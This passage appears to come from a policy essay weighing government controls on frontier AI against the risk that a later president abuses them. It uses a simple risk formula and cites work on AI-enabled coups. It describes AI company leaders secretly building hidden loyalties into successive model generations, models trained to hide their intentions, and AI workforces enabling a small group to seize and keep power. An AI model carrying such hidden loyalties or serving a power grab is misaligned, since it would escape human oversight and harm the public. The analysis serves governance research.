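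The Center for American Progress, from the other side of politics, says Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models. Under its proposal, any restriction would require public disclosure and court review, whichever law the president used, and Congress might be able to override it. The think tank worries about abuse and gives two hypothetical examples. In one, an administration secretly demands changes to what a model says before allowing its release. In the other, a president holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested.

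Anthropic suffered most from the improvised controls, yet Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) reports that its CEO, Dario Amodei, has proposed rules that would give regulators more power over frontier models. A company may reasonably prefer written rules to unpredictable letters, though a large developer may also hope that the rules will burden its smaller rivals.

This argument changes what we should compare a control with in the formula. Suppose a bounded law has a d of 2 and an m of 1, while the improvised controls that would appear without it have a d of 1 and an m of 3. If improvisation is certain, the law is better whatever h is, because it has the higher d and the lower m. The law adds nothing to the overall risk of misuse if the chance of improvisation is at least one in three.

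But this holds only if the law replaces the improvised powers. If a later president can use both, the law adds its own point of risk, and the answer again depends on whether h is below 2. So it matters a great deal whether a statute is the only legal way to restrict a model.

Another objection is that improvised powers may be safer because they are legally weak. The June letter relied on a doubtful reading of export law, and an official who expects to lose in court may hesitate before sending another. A clear statute would remove that hesitation. But courts can restrain officials only if someone sues, and Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that developers comply for fear of provoking something worse and never call the government's bluff. He expects the government to take control of frontier AI whatever anyone thinks of it, and wants Congress to pass even an imperfect law soon. He argues that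 laws written during a crisis tend to give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. In an emergency, a government would probably choose operating licences, which are quick to add but easy for a successor to abuse. The safer designs will be an option only if research on them starts before then.

A bounded law also has to specify what it regulates. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. A successor who inherited such a law would gain no new power over ordinary users, which is an advantage, but would also inherit a short list of companies to target.

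### If nobody controls the companies

Even if nobody builds AI controls, power won't stay where it is today. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to do so.

Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders. If AI systems replaced these people, a leader could have a workforce loyal only to him. That loyalty might also be secret. The head of an AI company could order obedient systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later generations, until an army bought the result. A few people might also keep the best systems for themselves, including those that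 plan strategy or break into computers. A usurper might not need many forces. Of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some took only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out.

This is an analysis of possible futures. When Forethought published it in April 2025, researchers had shown they could train a model to hide its intentions, but the deception was crude and easy to detect. All the routes depend on AI much more capable than the systems of that time, and several also require armies or governments to give it important work.

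If Forethought is right, m could be negative. Suppose mandatory audits for hidden loyalties lower the chance that a company's leader takes power by 1.5 points, while the government's new access to the company raises the chance that an official does so by 1 point. The total chance of lasting misuse then falls by half a point, so m is -0.5 and the audits are worth having even if they prevent no other catastrophe. If the access instead raises the chance that an official takes power by 2.5 points, m is 1 and the original trade-off applies again.

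Hadshar's later work acknowledges this problem. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that more government oversight could make it harder for a company to grab power but easier for officials to do so. Merging all frontier development into one national project is the clearest case. It would end the race between companies and might make models harder to steal, but it would leave nobody outside the project with the skill to check it. Forethought favors avoiding such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

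The best response is to choose controls that spread information and access among rivals. A successor who inherits a duty to inform his opponents gains little from it. Forethought recommends telling legislators from every major party what the most capable models can do, buying military AI from several suppliers, and ensuring that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup.

Forethought also puts some hope in contracts, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a reason for doubt, because contract terms protect the public only if the supplier can bear the consequences of insisting on them.

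Forethought admits that determined leaders could remove many of these protections, but replies that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they already had the means. Such opportunism is also the best reason to put safeguards on inherited powers. Hadshar adds that extreme concentration of power might not need a coup. Qureshi, introducing an interview with her, describes a future in which elections continue but may no longer matter. Hadshar thinks checks and balances that developed over centuries at human speed may not work against vast numbers of AI workers.

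### Whether people could undo the misuse

Much of the disagreement is about whether capture can be reversed, so two people who agree on how often successors capture institutions can still reach opposite verdicts. The risk of lasting misuse, m, is the added chance of any capture multiplied by the share of captures that become permanent. If a control raises the chance of capture by 10 points and one capture in ten is permanent, m is 1. If half are permanent, m is 5, and a control with a d of 2 is worth having only if h is below 0.4.

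People have often recovered from capture. Indian voters ended the Emergency, Ghana's cocoa board eventually paid farmers a decent share, and Zuma lost control of his party. But these recoveries all depended on people the ruler still needed or could not exclude, such as voters, officials, party rivals and soldiers. Fisher (*Liberty by Design*, 2025) points out that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians and that employees can expose illegal orders. An institution run entirely by machines has neither protection. According to 80,000 Hours, strikes would then achieve nothing, AI could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death, and a single dominant state would have no foreign enemies to fear.

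Compute controls could help make such a regime permanent. Leicht contrasts AI with the printing press, which early modern rulers were too weak to contain. A government that controlled chips and the best software could use its own AI to watch for competitors and stay ahead of them. But it would have to watch more and more machines as algorithms improved, and foreign rivals would keep building their own. A lockdown seems most likely to last if one country is already far ahead of the rest.

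| Point in dispute | What it affects |
|---|---|
| How likely a catastrophe is without the control | d |
| Whether a halt would work if some countries cheated | Mostly d |
| Whether governments would otherwise improvise something worse | d and m |
| Whether company leaders are more dangerous than officials | m, and whether it is negative |
| Whether permanent tyranny is worse than extinction | h |
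| Whether people could recover from a capture | m, through the share that is permanent |

The share of captures that become permanent will probably change over time. A president who misuses a licensing office still needs human soldiers, officials and judges, so past recoveries are a reasonable guide for now, but they will be a much worse one once AI does most of those jobs. A control could therefore be worth having today but too dangerous later. Fisher advises designing institutions on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. One way to apply this would be to tie a control's expiry to automation as well as to a date, so that Congress had to renew the control before the armed forces could replace soldiers with AI on a large scale.
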